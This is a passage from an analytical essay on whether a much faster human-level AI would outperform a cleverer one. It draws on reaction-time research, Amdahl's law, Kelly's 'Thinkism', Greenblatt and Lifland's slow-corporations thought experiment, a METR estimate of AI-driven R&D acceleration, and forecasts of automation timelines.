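| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made an ordinary programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that it came from more checking and fixing. The written specification, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents checked, but seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The adjustment explained much less of the gap in the news job, and all the models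 came from Anthropic, so other teams may fail for other reasons.

The agents that attacked HAWK also worked as a group, but any of them could work on the central question, and the finished attack could be judged by whether it recovered a key. In the sepsis job, no test could show how many missed cases were acceptable, and because the work was divided, most of the agents couldn't see the whole program. Adding more agents would give each an even smaller part of it.

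## Would a human-level mind run much faster equal a cleverer one?

The agents that ran shops and wrote sepsis software lacked abilities that most employees have, so their failures are weak evidence about how much speed would help a mind that has them. Suppose a machine could do everything a competent human researcher can, including learning on the job, but a hundred times faster. Bostrom would call this a speed superintelligence. It would have the capacity for insight that Vinge's dog lacked, but it might still fall short of a cleverer mind running at ordinary speed.

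### Quick people and clever people

People who react quickly in simple tests tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite a review that found this link across 172 studies and 53,542 participants. They call the link strong, but it was modest in their own data on 1,176 young adults. General intelligence, meaning whatever different mental tests have in common, correlated at 0.25 with speed at comparing patterns and 0.43 with speed at switching between sorting rules. These two kinds of speed were therefore associated with about 6% and 18% of the variation in intelligence, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

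The same people also attempted up to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. Those with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the remaining sixteen. Schirner and colleagues compared times puzzle by puzzle, so the slower times were not merely a result of higher scorers getting further into the test. Lucky guesses may still explain part of the result, since a weak solver who got a very hard puzzle right may have guessed quickly.

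To look for a mechanism, the researchers built simulated brains for 650 of the participants and connected each to a small circuit that chooses between two options as evidence builds up. When activity across the simulated brain was less synchronised, the circuit decided sooner, before enough evidence had built up, and made more mistakes.

The time a person spends on a puzzle is the number of mental steps multiplied by the time each step takes. Good solvers may be slow on hard puzzles because they take more steps before answering. At twice the speed, such a solver would take the same steps and give the same answer in half the time, so the finding does not imply that speeding up a mind would make it careless. If anything, it suggests that extra thinking time is useful, and a fast mind has more of it before any given deadline.

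Correlations between people are a poor guide to how speeding up one mind would affect it. Suppose the average reaction time is 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 50. With a correlation of 0.25, someone 50 milliseconds faster than average should score about 4 IQ points higher. Extending this trend to a reaction time of zero adds 22.5 points, less than the gap between many siblings. That extrapolation is meaningless because the trend describes people with similar speeds, and something else, such as general health, may make the same people both quick and clever. Schirner and colleagues also note that training people to respond faster does not improve their performance on other tests.

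### How fast does an AI think?

Counting operations per second would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than most people. Counting words is a little better. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, while a language model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500, which is 30 times as many. But the model may need far more words to reach the same answer. If a person takes time $T$ over a task and the model writes $n$ tokens at a rate of $r$ per second, the model is faster by a factor of

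$$\frac{T}{n/r}$$

If a task takes a person an hour, a model that needs 100,000 tokens and writes 100 a second finishes it only 3.6 times faster than the person. A model that writes half as quickly but needs only 10,000 tokens finishes it 18 times faster than the person.

A machine's speed can be meaningfully compared with a person's only on tasks that both can finish to the same standard. A machine may do sums a billion times faster than a person and write a routine letter a hundred times faster, yet never finish a good research paper. A speed superintelligence should be judged by how much faster than people it does the hardest work they can do, and that advantage could be much smaller than its advantage on easy tasks.

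Hardware limits this kind of speed more than it limits the number of copies. A language model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and each token passes through the network's layers in order, so extra processors help only to the extent that they can share the work within each step. Ordinary processors reached 3 billion cycles a second in 2002, and the fastest on sale two decades later ran at about twice that rate. At 6 billion cycles a second, light travels only 5 centimetres per cycle, so sending signals between distant chips adds further delay.

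A developer can therefore trade the number of AIs against their speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine a future company that has 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and uses a fifth of them to run artificial researchers. On their assumptions, that fifth could run 10 million researchers at human speed or 200,000 at fifty times human speed. The fifty includes a factor of three from working day and night.

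### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any project that mixes thinking with other things. Let the project take one unit of time, of which a share $f$ is thinking and the rest is waiting for trials, deliveries and other people. If thinking becomes $s$ times faster, it takes $f/s$ and the rest still takes $1-f$. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

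$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f=0.8$ and $s=100$, the new time is $0.2+0.008=0.208$, so the project runs 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 0.2, which limits the speedup to a factor of 5.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
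| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose an engineer needs 100 days to stop the delivery robot from slipping on wet ramps: 80 days of thinking and ten trials of two days each. The same engineer thinking 100 times faster would finish in 20.8 days. A cleverer engineer at normal speed, who needs half as much thought and only two trials, would take 44 days, which is still slower. But an engineer who saw the problem almost at once, and needed only ten days of thought and one trial, would finish in 12. The fast engineer could not match that at any thinking speed if they still ran all ten trials, because the trials alone take 20 days.

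A fast mind can thus outperform a somewhat cleverer one in fields like mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking. But the mind that needs fewer observations has the advantage when most of the time is spent waiting for experiments or other events to finish.

### "Thinkism"

In the 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, named and criticised the assumption that a superhuman AI would soon cure ageing and solve most other problems because it could think so well. Kelly argued that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything biologists have published, because the published experiments do not contain the answer. Someone has to run new experiments, which must wait for cells to grow. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but thought physical processes would largely determine how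 fast it could go.

The argument combines the information limit with Amdahl's law. Both parts are right, but the argument doesn't establish how much of the work thinking faster can't shorten, and that share determines whether a fast mind speeds up a science by a factor of two or a hundred.

In the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to estimate how much extra intelligence helps with a task. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. He also listed other factors that can limit progress. Experiments and machines can only run so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where only a larger accelerator can supply them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.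 Laws, habits and the need for consent slow clinical trials and the spread of new technology, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

Amodei nevertheless predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He expected only this roughly tenfold speedup even though the systems he imagined would be cleverer than Nobel prize winners, work 10 to 100 times faster than people, and run in millions of copies. By Amdahl's law, even a hundredfold increase in thinking speed would produce a tenfold gain only if thinking took up 91% of the time. Waiting takes up far more than the other 9% in biology today, so the prediction depends on changing how biologists work.

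### Doing away with the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the faster thinker follows the same plan as before, but the best plan depends on how long thinking takes. Our engineer, running at 100 times normal speed, could do another 80 days' worth of thinking about the design of the trials in less than a day. If that halved the number of trials, the project would take 0.8 days for the original thinking, 0.8 for the extra planning and 10 for the trials. The total would be 11.6 days, which is 8.6 times faster than at normal speed, although the formula put the limit at 5.

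The engineer can also think while waiting. During a two-day trial, the engineer has the equivalent of 200 days to analyse earlier results, prepare for every likely outcome and look for a quicker test.

People have often escaped slow steps in this way. The Wright brothers spent two seasons flying gliders at Kitty Hawk, with disappointing results. Late in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel at home in Ohio and tested some 200 wing shapes in about two months. Amodei makes a similar point about medicine. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and a small benefit, like the improvement in the lobby experiment, takes far more cases to detect than a large one. More thinking beforehand might find a better drug, which would need a shorter trial.

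This is how speed can look like cleverness from outside, since a mind that has had years to plan its experiments will seem to need remarkably few. But if the robot must complete at least one two-day trial before anyone will trust it on a ramp, the project can never run more than 50 times faster. Some questions, such as whether a drug does harm after ten years, have no known shortcut. It also takes judgement to recognise which slow steps are unnecessary, so this reply to Kelly works better for a fast human mind than for today's models.

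### Companies with slow employees

Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse off a company would be if its staff thought more slowly. They compare three imaginary AI developers with the same total amount of computation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Like today's, after rapid hiring | All like the world's best 100 |
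| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

SlowCorp is in effect NormalCorp with fewer employees, who think 50 times more slowly, and computers that run at normal speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers are fast, numerous and excellent AI systems. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should speed up the discovery of better algorithms at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold.

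Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some differences between the two steps. Extra employees get in each other's way, so a fiftyfold increase in staff at AutomatedCorp counts for about as much as the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, since $50^{0.3}$ and $5^{0.7}$ are both a little over 3. They also consider whether NormalCorp already has a good balance of staff and chips, like a farmer who would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is at such a point, because the computation it uses grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and stayed useful throughout.

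Amdahl's law shows that the farmer's problem deserves more weight. Suppose thinking takes up only 20% of NormalCorp's time. If its staff thought 50 times more slowly, a project would take $0.8+0.2\times 50=10.8$ times as long, which agrees with the guess about SlowCorp. If they thought 50 times faster, the project would run only $1/(0.8+0.004)=1.24$ times faster. It is therefore consistent to believe that slow employees would be a disaster and that fast ones would barely help. To get a twentyfold gain from a fiftyfold increase in thinking speed alone, thinking would have to take up 97% of the time.

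Greenblatt and Lifland answer this kind of objection by imagining aliens who naturally think as slowly as SlowCorp's staff. The aliens could make the same argument about diminishing returns and would be wrong, so Greenblatt and Lifland ask why people at NormalCorp should trust it. But the aliens could check how they spend their time. In the example, thinking would fill 93% of it, so they would correctly expect a lot from faster thought. For NormalCorp's staff, the figure would be only 20%. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a detailed analysis could show that the two cases differ, though they doubt anyone can do it reliably without experiments. The time shares don't settle the question either, because fast researchers would reorganise the work, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also better and more numerous.

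A commenter on *Slow corporations* suspects that research is limited by the number of experiments it can run on models nearly as large as the best ones. Growth in computation since 2012 did not make those experiments more plentiful, because the best models grew too. Greenblatt tentatively replies that fast researchers could work on models that cost about a thousandth as much to train, giving up a bit over four years of progress in algorithms but running many more experiments. The commenter doubts that small models would have been enough in the past. Even unlimited experiments on a model the size of GPT-2, from 2019, might not have revealed how to train a model to reason, because GPT-2 was too weak to learn it.

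### A first measurement

AI research now moves fast enough, and uses AI enough, for outsiders to try to measure AI's effect on its pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, was based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with its researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

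The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On an index combining many benchmarks, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

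METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that hiring and other changes accounted for the rest. If so, AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

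Staff felt a much larger effect on their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two figures, because if AI speeds up half of the work 12 times and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole runs about 1.8 times faster. The match may be a coincidence, since employees voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Another possible explanation is that the extra work is less valuable. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. The ideas they once skipped were probably less promising than the ones they tried, so discoveries would grow more slowly than the number of experiments.

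Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled a similar bottleneck in Anthropic's programming, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In the simplest case, a company needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work takes half of everyone's time. Even instant coding would then at most double the output of both. If a company's output of code much more than doubles, it must be using code in place of other work, for instance by testing ideas that people would once have rejected after some thought.

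METR's estimate covers tasks whose results a computer or a language model can grade. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warned that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated. The models also fall short of the human-level mind assumed in the argument about pure speed. They could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". But METR did not find that a shortage of data or computing power was about to stop the acceleration, and it worried that the effect could compound as each model helps build the next.

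### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, expects the other inputs to matter for much longer. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which he and Matthew Barnett wrote for Epoch AI in 2025, estimates that private research and development accounts for only about 10% of American productivity growth, while investment in more equipment and buildings per worker accounts for about 50%. Companies seem to agree, since the United States spends roughly five times as much on such capital as on research. If research alone ran ten times faster, its contribution would rise from 10 to 100 and the total from 100 to 190, so productivity growth would not quite double.

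Research needs laboratories and instruments as well as people to think. Erdil and Barnett add that researchers do many things besides reasoning, so an AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too. On this view, millions of fast minds in a data centre would change the economy less than ordinary automation across every industry.

These figures probably understate the value of ideas, because economists count a factory's purchase of a better machine as capital, although somebody had to invent the machine first. The figures also describe the whole economy. A fast mind should meet the fewest delays in AI research, which depends less on laboratories and more on computers, so AI research could accelerate suddenly even while other fields change slowly.

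Erdil does not rule that out. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed on, including that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning. Patel's own forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts the sceptics' point that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at work.

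Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person.
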